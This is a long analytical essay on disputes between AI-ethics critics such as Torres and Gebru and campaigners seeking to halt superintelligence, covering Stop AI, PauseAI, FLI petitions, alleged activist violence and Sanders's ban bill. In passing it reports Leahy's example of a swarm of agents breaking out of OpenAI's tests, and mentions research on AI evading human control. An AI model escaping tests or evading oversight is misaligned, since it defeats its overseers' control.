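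Some people in Stop AI object to AGI for reasons that would still apply if it were proven safe. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes an organiser who said in a 2024 press release that he would find life "not worth living" if AI replaced people in making scientific discoveries and took over their jobs. Torres similarly asks readers to value our species "as an end in itself".

The group's politics have since moved closer to Torres's. Morgan (2026), who spent time with its members for UnHerd, found them talking about surveillance, autonomous weapons, resource use and job losses as well as extinction. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its leaders, blamed corporations for "running the world" and said her motive was anti-establishment and anti-fascist. Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion were mentoring them. Much of this change came after Torres's review and so can't explain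 the endorsement, but the original proposal already covered many present harms.

Torres names the permanent ban as the point of agreement, and there is no reason to doubt it. But Stop AI's demand, motives and choice of opponents all suited Torres better than PauseAI's did, so we can't tell from this case alone which mattered most. Torres's response to a group that wanted a permanent ban and admired Yudkowsky would be a better test.

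Torres's endorsement of Stop AI was personal, and other critics could reasonably judge the group differently. Its slogans clearly convey a message Emily Bender objects to, that AI is imminent and all-powerful. But its plan to ban general-purpose models and leave some room for specialised tools is close to Gebru's recommendation of well-scoped systems.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought frightening people too much made them shut down. In November, according to Morgan, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated that the group was softening its message. Hall says Kirchner later asked for access to the group's money, hit him in the head several times when he refused, and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI says it expelled Kirchner and warned the police. Kirchner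 disappeared the same week, so these accounts come from one side.

On Friday 21 November an internal message at OpenAI claimed that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". That morning somebody had called the police about a man allegedly making threats near the offices, and a police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. OpenAI's security team later told staff that there was no sign of an active threat. Stop AI said it had feared that Kirchner might get a weapon but knew of no specific threat.

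The San Francisco Standard later reported, as Techdirt recounts, that callers had told police he threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. City Journal cautioned that it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he missed a court hearing about an earlier protest, so the warrant isn't evidence of a threat. By Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he vanished.

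Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms", as it had promised in its proposal to do if anyone turned violent. PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence and said it had nothing to do with Stop AI. Torres also denounced his actions and said, in remarks that Futurism repeats, "I have been worried about people in the AI-safety crowd resorting to violence."

Torres had indeed warned earlier in 2025 that nobody should be surprised if people in that community began to talk about force, military strikes or "targeted killings" to prevent AGI, and blamed mostly Yudkowsky's writing. If the allegations about Kirchner are true, the warning was partly right, because a man who believed AGI would kill everyone gave up on nonviolence. But he came from the group Torres supported, which was hostile to much of the "AI-safety crowd" in which Torres now included him.

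The TESCREAL critique doesn't explain this case well. Kirchner could become desperate without hoping for posthumans or trillions of digital minds. Friends told Morgan that he had been under great stress and that the thought of AI harming his sister was consuming him. Someone who wanted AGI banned forever could feel that fear as strongly as someone who wanted it built later.

There had also been warning signs within Stop AI. Weiss-Blatt found a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The post was more than a year old when Torres praised the group in Truthdig. There is no evidence that Torres had seen it, but it is the kind of talk Torres expected from Yudkowsky's readers.

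### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The argument about rhetoric and violence returned in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house and then threatened to burn OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he was never one of its activists. Its statement, quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), wished Altman and his family safety and peace. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped taking part after the group told him firmly that it would.

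Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". Torres had said almost the same thing a year earlier, and also blamed Yudkowsky. But Weiss-Blatt applies the argument to PauseAI and Stop AI as well, and thinks such groups can radicalise young, anxious followers without calling for violence.

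Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is too easy to lump such groups together. He distinguishes people who want to destroy technology violently from people who campaign for regulation or a pause. He warned that ignoring the campaigners' concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, another Stop AI leader, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising would "give people something other than violence to do".

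After the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). A comment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) rejected blaming the AI safety community. But it warned that "arguments about stakes this high can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action", and said that preventing radicalisation therefore needed constant effort.

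The cases of two young men, one missing and one accused, can't show how often extinction warnings lead to violence. A very large number of people have heard the warnings, and campaigns may have led some desperate people to petitions and marches instead of violence. Violence also can't show that a warning is false. It would be just as wrong to hold Torres responsible for Kirchner because of a T-shirt.

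Claiming that disaster is close may be more dangerous than claiming that it is possible. Someone who expects to die within two years may feel there is no time for elections or court cases, whereas someone who shares Torres's view of the timing has decades to persuade people. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, told others in the movement to stop saying that "AGI may kill us all by 2027". Torres's position is safer in this respect than Yudkowsky's or that of the early Stop AI, but the review's claim that annihilation is "inevitable" if anyone ever builds superintelligence could still frighten a reader who thinks somebody is about to build it.

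The group's best-known case since then has been Kaufmyn's. She and other protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front doors in February 2025 and sat down in front of them, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Although the group had once shouted at safety researchers, two AI researchers who warn about extinction took her side. Stuart Russell testified for her, and David Krueger, the founder of the safety group Evitable, said she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

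The jury convicted her. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she received a two-week sentence and that her lawyer expected her to serve seven days. Her defence was necessity, which generally requires that the defendant acted to prevent an imminent harm. Torres thinks superintelligence is nowhere near, and so would have been a poor witness for that defence.

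## Do the critics accept safety figures who turn against their own movement?

Torres used to be a longtermist. For roughly a decade, Torres attended longtermist conferences, spoke at institutions such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and published dozens of articles defending the worldview, according to Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. Shortly before Christmas 2019, Torres posted that longtermism would lead to catastrophe if enough people accepted it. Torres published a detailed critique in *Aeon* two years later.

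One of the two people who coined "TESCREAL" once belonged to the movement, so the critics presumably accept that people can leave it. Two halt advocates, Connor Leahy and Holly Elmore, have also turned against much of the safety movement, and some of their criticisms could have come from Gebru or Torres. But when Torres wrote about Leahy in August 2026, Torres complained that he was presenting a history of Silicon Valley almost identical to the critics' own.

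### How Torres left

Torres's doubts began in 2018, on reading *Here Be Dragons* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar broadly sympathetic to longtermism. Häggström was uneasy about Bostrom's calculation of how much tiny reductions in existential risk are worth. He imagined the CIA telling the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany was building a doomsday weapon and had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. A president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany.

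If only people alive today count, the attack would prevent 8,000 expected deaths (one millionth of 8 billion) but kill more than 80 million people. The comparison favors the attack once the future that humanity stands to lose contains more than about 80 trillion people, and longtermists often expect far more.

Torres gave up this way of valuing the future, along with the posthuman utopia that makes the numbers so large. The change was quite quick, since Torres was still presenting work at a two-month workshop in Sweden in 2017, according to Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*. But Torres still believed that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. So someone can convert as Torres did and still warn about extinction.

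Torres's politics also moved away from the movement's. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres complains that effective altruists work within existing systems and give almost no serious thought to how those systems, including colonialism, made people poor. This objection would still apply to longtermists who renounced digital minds.

Torres also claims to have lost a place at FLI after suggesting a moratorium on AI. Torres is the only source for this, and is not a neutral witness to the movement's reasons after years of fighting it. If the account is right, FLI later adopted much the same idea, first in its 2023 letter and then in its call for a prohibition. FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes any AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including concentration of power. Torres could fairly feel that FLI had taken up an unwelcome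 suggestion without thanking the person who made it, and the dispute with Leahy involves a similar grievance.

### Leahy's history and the question of credit

Leahy is now the US executive director of ControlAI, which grew out of his company Conjecture. He says in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that as a teenager he hoped to cure diseases by building an AI that could automate science. OpenAI's GPT-2 shocked him in 2019 because it had learned general skills from raw data. He built his own version in his college dorm room, thinking this would help him understand it, but found that he could build such a system without understanding it. He now wants governments to make it a crime to create superintelligence, as it is to build a nuclear bomb.

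In 2024 he and several co-authors published *The Compendium*, which blames the AGI race partly on ideology and criticises the safety establishment. Wright interviewed him about that ideology on 17 July 2026 in *The Ideology Behind AI* (Wright, 2026). Its outline has headings on the milieu that produced Amodei and other AI "titans", on Yudkowsky, on effective altruism's effects on big tech and on the "cult" in Silicon Valley culture.

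Torres complained the following month, connecting Leahy's history with the erasure of marginalised voices, especially those of Black women such as Gebru. Torres may have had a different appearance in mind, but this one is similar enough in outline to the critics' account to make the reaction understandable.

The two histories overlap most in the middle. In The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the TESCREAL bundle and traces its modern form to the Extropians of the late 1980s and early 1990s. *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode with Leahy and Soares as guests, also begins with the Extropians and gives Yudkowsky a pivotal role. The word "cult" has a precedent too, since Torres quoted a prominent member of the San Francisco scene in 2023 as saying that the scene had become a "full grown apocalypse cult".

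The histories differ more at the beginning. Gebru and Torres start with eugenics, which appears in neither the outline of Wright's interview nor the summary of the earlier podcast. They also list cosmism as a separate part of the TESCREAL bundle. Wright's outline has headings on whether today's race is a market failure and on what is really driving the titans, whereas Torres ranks the pursuit of utopia above profit as a cause of the race.

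Gebru and Torres made this argument before *The Compendium* did. When FLI published its pause letter in 2023, a year before *The Compendium* came out, Torres was already arguing that longtermists had created the problem they now feared, according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

The TESCREAL critique came first, but that doesn't show that Leahy borrowed from it. Scholars look for shared mistakes to tell whether one manuscript was copied from another, because two honest scribes will agree wherever both are right. The path from the Extropians through Yudkowsky to the AI companies is mostly public record, and Leahy has spent years among the people involved, so he could have worked it out himself. It would be much more suspicious if he also began with Francis Galton or singled out cosmism, because few people would make those connections on their own.

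He might still owe the critics a mention. An academic who reaches a result independently has to cite whoever published it first. Podcast guests follow looser rules, but one explaining the ideology behind AI could easily name the people who have written the most about it.

The charge of erasure is more serious, and it has a history. MIT Media Lab's *Black women, AI, and overcoming historical patterns of abuse* describes research by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT on the tactics people use to discredit Black women. Their examples include Amazon's attack on research by Joy Buolamwini and Deb Raji, which more than 70 AI researchers defended. They say that people used the same tactics against Gebru. It is easy to see why Torres would be alert to the problem, but Torres is accusing Leahy of telling the women's story without them, not of attacking their work as Amazon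 did.

Torres has a better case against the press than against Leahy personally. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* finds it odd that the resignation of someone as junior as Coxon caused a political scramble when his claims weren't new. Journalists seem to find a warning more interesting when it comes from someone who has just resigned. Leahy benefits from this too because his story about the dorm room makes him an insider who changed his mind. Still, Democracy Now! interviewed both Gebru and Leahy in 2026, so at least that programme wasn't ignoring her.

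Leahy also sounds less like the critics when he talks about the danger itself. He told Democracy Now! that AI companies' official risk ratings are "marketing", meaning that they reassure people about a danger he believes is real. Gebru and Bender might use the same word, but they object to the warnings themselves. His main example of harm was the swarm of agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests, and he spent the rest of the interview on superintelligence.

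Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI, speaking from jail on the same programme, was much closer to the TESCREAL critique. She talked about surveillance, lost jobs and the use of AI in Gaza as well as extinction. She said the companies' chief executives "think they're going to be uploaded and made immortal".

### Elmore against the insiders

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, came to AI safety through effective altruism. She told Shapira in *Let’s CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that when she first asked why nobody was talking to the public about AI, people in the movement said the subject was too weird and would make the community look bad. They preferred to solve alignment themselves. After ChatGPT came out and polls found most Americans would support a pause, she expected her friends to be delighted, but they weren't.

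Elmore's final break was over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. PauseAI US organised launch events for it in about four American cities, but the LessWrong community seemed more excited about critiques of the book than the book itself. Shapira agreed with her, but also reported the LessWrong team's defence that the site exists to discuss new ideas and has no duty to promote anybody. This is a reasonable policy for a website, but Elmore took it as proof that the community had never mainly wanted to save the world.

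She is harshest about people who take jobs at AI companies. She called Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" when he joined Anthropic, and said nobody can be serious about safety and work there. In her view, core members of the old movement own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI and partly hope their company will win and bring about the singularity. She calls the result "a coup of everyone on Earth".

Torres had attacked the reasoning behind such careers in Current Affairs. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, argued that a good person could take a job at a harmful company, because otherwise someone worse would take it and give less of the salary away. Torres and the interviewer, Nathan Robinson, thought this logic would also allow a kind person to become a concentration camp guard. (MacAskill says that some jobs are too immoral for anyone to take, but Torres thinks he has no good way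 of saying which.)

Safety researchers can make a similar argument for joining Anthropic, that whoever took the job instead would be less cautious. This overlooks that a well-known safety researcher makes the company more respectable, which an unknown replacement would not. But if every cautious person refused to work there, the most dangerous systems in the world would be run by people who weren't worried about them. Elmore answers that safety research needs outside regulation first, because researchers now either work for the companies or depend on them for access to their models.

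Elmore also disputes the idea that these are family quarrels. She brought up Torres's phrase, the "narcissism of small differences", and rejected it, saying that such conflicts may be the most real of all because the two sides have removed every other disagreement and found the one that matters. For her, that disagreement is about whether a small group may decide the future for everyone else.

Elmore took this further in October 2026, when she told Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, that Yudkowsky had once planned a coup of his own. She meant the idea that MIRI would build an AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. She also objected to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.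 She said he had left out humanity's consent. Shapira replied that the proposal had consent built in, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer to succeeding.

Elmore has the stronger argument, because predicting what people would agree to is different from asking them. Even a doctor who is sure that a patient would want an operation has to ask first when the patient is awake.

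But her objection differs somewhat from Torres's. If most people on Earth voted to build a superintelligence and replace themselves with digital minds, Elmore's main objection would no longer apply, but Torres would still think it a terrible idea. Elmore told Shapira that after a pause "maybe we restart it and we go somewhere cool eventually", and that there might one day be a way to build a superintelligence that is good for people.

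She probably isn't a TESCREAList by Torres's 2026 test, since leaving a possibility open is very different from thinking we ought to pursue it. The loosest 2023 definition might include her because of her past in effective altruism and rationalism, but if past links count, it would also include Torres.

### What would a convert have to do?

Torres says in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that it is reasonable for TESCREALists to dislike the label, but that they are still TESCREALists. One commenter replied that people could say the same about any slur. By Torres's reasoning, rejecting the label isn't enough to stop being a TESCREAList, so a convert needs to know what else is required.

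The table separates what Gebru and Torres have said from what their conduct suggests.

| Possible requirement | Basis | Leahy | Elmore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the posthuman goal | Stated in Torres's 2026 test | Wants superintelligence made a crime, which doesn't settle the matter | Leaves a later superintelligence open |
| Leave the movement's institutions | Inferred from Torres's own departure | Criticises the safety establishment but helps to run ControlAI | Has left effective altruism and rationalism |
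| Take present harms seriously | Gebru's priority, but only inferred as a condition | Talks mostly about extinction and loss of control | Talks about democratic control, but mostly about future systems |
| Credit earlier critics | Torres's complaint about Leahy, inferred as a condition | Torres objects to how he tells the history | Unclear |

The first requirement has the best support. Jacobin (2025) likewise describes the vision of digital beings replacing biological humans as central to what Torres opposes. This requirement is also the hardest to check, because campaigners can want superintelligence banned for many reasons, and few volunteer their views on mind uploading.

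Whether someone has left the movement's institutions is easier to check, but it is a poor guide to what they believe. Häggström remained sympathetic to longtermism, and he wrote the passage that helped Torres leave. Leaving can also mean losing income. About ten effective altruists published a long critique of their own movement anonymously in 2023 because they feared for their careers and funding, so some people who still work in the movement may already agree with much of what Torres says about it.

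Gebru clearly cares more about present harms than about superintelligence. Torres's support for Stop AI fits that priority, but it can't show that Torres would reject someone who campaigned only on extinction.

A halt advocate could object that a campaign to stop AGI can't be this selective about its allies' beliefs. Elmore says that between 60% and 80% of the public support PauseAI US's platform, depending on the question, and most of those people have presumably never heard of extropianism. She also says that people still come to PauseAI because they have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that the book clearly affected Bernie Sanders. If she is right, two people whom Torres regards as TESCREALists helped persuade a senator to propose the permanent ban that Torres wants. A campaign that required its members to hold a particular view of posthumans would have excluded them.

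The critics can reply that a movement that forgets who warned it will repeat its mistakes. The founders of several AI laboratories thought the technology was dangerous and decided they should build it themselves, and Leahy made a smaller version of that mistake with GPT-2. Elmore says Yudkowsky took longer than he needed to accept that the answer was governance or a treaty. If Torres's account of FLI is accurate, the institute heard the case for a moratorium years before it called for a pause, but didn't want to hear it from Torres.

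This is a good argument for giving credit, but a weak one for demanding a change of worldview. People can learn from a warning without sharing the philosophy of whoever gave it, as Torres did from Häggström. Demanding that Leahy or Elmore settle what should happen to our species in a thousand years could drive away supporters the campaign needs now. Giving credit is much less risky. A lobbyist might lose a conservative lawmaker's attention by bringing up Gebru, but Leahy would risk almost nothing by naming her on a podcast about the ideology behind AI.

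## Have critics and halt advocates signed the same calls?

The first large petition to halt AI development, FLI's letter of 28 March 2023, cited the critics' own research. The letter asked for a six-month pause, and its references included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Three days later the paper's authors, including Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply criticising the letter, even though FLI had given them the kind of credit that Torres says Leahy withheld.

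### What the critics wanted instead of a pause

Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter, which called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked for a pause that included all the key companies and that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter quoted OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

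In their reply, which DAIR (2023) published, the paper's authors mostly criticised the letter's reasons. They wrote that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored exploited workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the growing power of a few companies. This focus did not surprise them, because FLI was a longtermist organisation whose vision of the future included posthumans and trillions of digital people. They also thought that describing software as a mind encourages people to trust what ChatGPT produces and shifts blame away from its makers, as Gebru still argues.

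They asked for transparency laws that would require companies to make clear when people were looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, such as immigrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

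A pause on training would have done little for most of these people, because companies could have kept selling their existing models and the workers would have kept filtering. A disclosure law could have covered existing models too. But a pause and a disclosure law don't conflict, and the authors never argue in the reply that anyone should train a larger model. They approved of some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. Since they counted synthetic media among the ongoing harms, their claim that the letter addressed none of those harms is too strong.

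In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. Giving a number, as MIRI's draft treaty now does, would easily fix that. It would not resolve her other complaint, that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said.

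Torres objected to the next big petition on similar grounds. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres answered that elites care about extinction because it would affect them directly, but don't sign statements like this about smaller disasters that harm marginalised people. Torres argued that marginalised people would lose if AGI killed everyone, but also if the money went into preventing a hypothetical disaster, because they would still be ignored.

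This argument is about how to divide money and attention, and it is strongest if the disaster is very unlikely. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which Torres was demanding two years later, because the companies would bear most of the burden.

### Who signed the superintelligence statement?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further than its 2023 pause letter by calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It also gave a wider range of reasons. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and lost freedom, dignity and civil liberties among people's concerns, with extinction at the end. This list is closer to the 2023 reply than the pause letter was, although the statement still doesn't mention data theft or exploited workers.

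More than 71,000 people have signed. News reports concentrated on the oddest combinations of signatories, as in O'Brien's (2025) *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The Future of Life Institute's launch announcement names more than twenty signatories, but not Gebru, Torres, Bender, Hanna or Mitchell. Organizations choose names for press releases to impress readers, so these omissions don't show whether any of the five signed. Even absence from the full list would prove little, because people leave petitions unsigned for many reasons, including not being asked.

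Torres had called for a permanent ban five days before the launch. Someone with that view could sign the statement because it would stop the race now, or refuse because it describes how the race could start again.

In the notes for their 27 October podcast, Bender and Hanna listed the statement under the heading "TESCREALism". The same segment covered a company that offers to help parents choose embryos with a higher predicted IQ. The heading shows that they associated the statement with TESCREAL ideology, but it doesn't show what they thought of the prohibition itself.

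The people who did sign disagreed about what they were signing. In FLI's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained what had to happen "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous. Gebru and Torres criticise researchers for pursuing "safe AGI", and Bengio's remark is open to the same criticism, while Moore's is not. On this question, Torres is closer to Moore than to most of the computer scientists on the list.

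Nate Soares backed the statement although he would have written a different one. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Soares wanted to avoid the narcissism of small differences. Torres uses that phrase to dismiss quarrels within the TESCREAL movement, whereas Soares used it as a reason to put quarrels aside. His approach suits petitions, which would get few signatures if everybody insisted on their own wording, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the difference is large.

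### Where Aguirre and Gebru would draw the line

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre would ban AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, meaning roughly that they can act without direction, do many kinds of task and do them very well. A system that lacked one of these properties could remain in use as what he calls "Tool AI". A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for instance, may be better at it than any chemist, but it does nothing else and doesn't act without direction.

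Gebru's remedy sounds similar. UC Davis School of Law's *CILS Presents Dr. Timnit Gebru, DAIR Founder and Executive Director* describes a talk in which she urges researchers to build "small, constrained, task specific models" and presents work from DAIR in which such models outperform general ones. The two standards agree about some systems and disagree about others:

| Example | Aguirre's rule | Gebru and Torres's standard |
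|---|---|---|
| A program that looks for tuberculosis in X-rays | Allowed | Acceptable if it passes tests for that task |
| A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but cannot act alone | Allowed, because it has little autonomy | Unacceptable, because it has no defined use to test |
| An agent that can do most office work unsupervised | Barred | Unacceptable, for the same reason as the chatbot |
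| A system that only watches a border for migrants | Allowed, because it is narrow | Well-scoped, but the 2023 reply objects to "digital border walls" |

They could support the same law on the office agent. They would disagree about the chatbot, and much of today's industry depends on chatbots. The border system would also be a problem for a joint bill, because a narrow system can do its job perfectly when the job itself is wrong. Aguirre might dislike the border system as much as Gebru does, but he designed his rule to stop machines from escaping human control, and a border force controls this system.

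New evidence would also affect their arguments differently. If a general model outperformed DAIR's small ones at some task, Gebru could no longer argue that small models perform better at that task, but her argument about testing would still hold. Aguirre's argument only requires small models to be good enough that nobody has to risk building a general one.

### The "pro-human" coalition

In March 2026 FLI and conservative, progressive and civil society organisations announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it, and its priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". FLI's head of communications, Ben Cumming, said no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for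 the same thing".

Some of this could have come from the critics. In a summary, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) warns against replacing people in more and more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Three years earlier, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" had accused FLI of ignoring the concentration of power.

A sceptic might think FLI has simply learned which subjects attract support. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, so anyone who wants unions to join a campaign has to talk about jobs. The Inquirer adds that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears, so people can evidently sign with FLI without accepting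 its view of extinction.

How FLI uses its money and staff is better evidence than a declaration. In the same month, it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companions, including training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting dangerous apps. This work addresses a present harm and would be worth doing even if superintelligence were impossible. Critics on the left might still object to the partner, since the agencies were acting on Governor Ron DeSantis's instruction.

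### Sanders and the "doomers"

The critics and the halt advocates compete most directly for Sanders as an ally, because he has spent his career on the labour issues that Bender and Hanna want AI policy to address. In December 2025 he warned in The Guardian of a superintelligent AI taking control of the planet, and cited his talks with Geoffrey Hinton. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, an article for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Muldowney (2025) asked him to stop taking cues from "AI Doomers".

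Muldowney also criticised a report from Sanders's Senate committee predicting that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. The committee had used ChatGPT for the analysis and hadn't spoken to any of the workers whose jobs were under threat. But she supported several of the report's recommendations, including a 32-hour working week, profit-sharing and a "robot tax". She could back these measures without accepting the forecast, just as a tactical ally could back a ban on superintelligence without accepting the predictions used to justify it.

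Sanders later appeared in a viral video with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer whose nonprofit, Palisade Research, studies how AI can evade human control. In late April 2026, Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation", with Max Tegmark, David Krueger and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel and attacked nearly everything said in it. When Tegmark spoke happily of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", Hanna's response was "endless screaming".

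Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing and spent most of the time on doom. Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy in Washington, had seen him a few weeks earlier at a press conference with union leaders. She said he was "really on point" there about the industry's plans for workers, apart from a few doomer phrases. Her account suggests that he had added extinction to his older concerns, though the panel shows that he sometimes gives it most of his time.

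Bender also disputed Sanders's claim that the Senate had held no serious discussions of the threat, pointing out that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI forums had been entirely about it. Her correction is fair, but the other eight forums had different subjects, so the threat did not dominate the agenda.

Her objection to a treaty is weaker. She said that in nuclear treaties governments make promises about their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover private companies. Other treaties already do that. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and private companies made most of them. Maréchal raised a more serious objection, which is that nuclear weapons exist and armies have tested them, but nobody has built a superintelligence.

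Tegmark told the panel that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, and Hanna was right to ask what polling he meant. Tegmark had used the same figure when FLI launched its statement, and it probably comes from FLI's own poll, in which only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. But someone can want more regulation without having an opinion about superintelligence. The poll's more relevant result is that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

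In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill's pause would last until the federal government had safety regulations, and a new Cabinet-level agency would oversee the technology. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist would gain nothing from the ban, but might gain a lot from the agency if Congress gave it power over disclosure and working conditions.

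Other people on the left think Sanders is worried about the wrong threat. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is "the technofascists". LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* uses Sanders as an example of a politician who opposes Silicon Valley but repeats its claim that an AI revolution is near, while a huge speculative bubble grows unnoticed. Hanna made a similar point on the podcast. A ban on AI that can do everything won't protect anyone if investors lose their money because AI can't do what the companies promised.

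### The case for signing together

The simplest argument for a joint campaign is that the two groups want to restrain the same companies. Those companies have plenty of money for lobbying, and the super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump already treat demands for regulation as the work of "doomers". Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, takes little part in the quarrel between the two groups. She told the Inquirer that money flowing to opposing camps had polarised the field, and she thinks this weakens the response to AI just when its effects on civil rights need more attention.

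The critics also have bargaining power. If the public cares least about extinction, FLI needs partners who can speak credibly about work and surveillance. Gebru or Hanna could offer to support a pause in return for disclosure rules in the same bill. They would benefit from those rules even if superintelligence never came.

Maréchal put the opposing case most directly, arguing that progressives in Washington are falling for the idea that the enemy of their enemy is their friend. Effective altruists are quarrelling with the pro-Trump technology executives whom progressives also oppose, and their heavy spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks makes an alliance more tempting. Bender added that neither side represents the interests of most people.

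The word "fallacy", which Maréchal also used, is too strong, because an enemy's enemy can be useful without being a friend. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany without becoming communist. But such alliances are risky, and these partners fell out over Europe almost as soon as they had won.

Tegmark had told Sanders that people could have all the great benefits of AI without superintelligence. Hanna took this to mean that he would have little quarrel with the companies if they gave up superintelligence, however powerful they remained. If she is right, the coalition might break up once a ban passed, because FLI could declare victory and leave the critics to deal with everything else. That risk is a good reason for the critics to insist that the first bill include their own demands. It is a weaker reason to stay out of the coalition, because they would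 then face the same companies with fewer allies.

The worry about credibility is harder to settle by negotiation. If Gebru signed an FLI statement, reporters would notice because she has criticised FLI for years. Some readers would conclude that superintelligence must be a real danger if even she says so, and they might also start to trust FLI on subjects where she doesn't. She can avoid most of this by writing her own statement. She and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors did that in 2023, when they supported watermarking in a text that condemned the rest of FLI's letter, and Muldowney did it with the 32-hour week. A separate statement is less likely to make headlines than a joint one, but legislators can count it as support for the same measure.

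### Why two camps are too few

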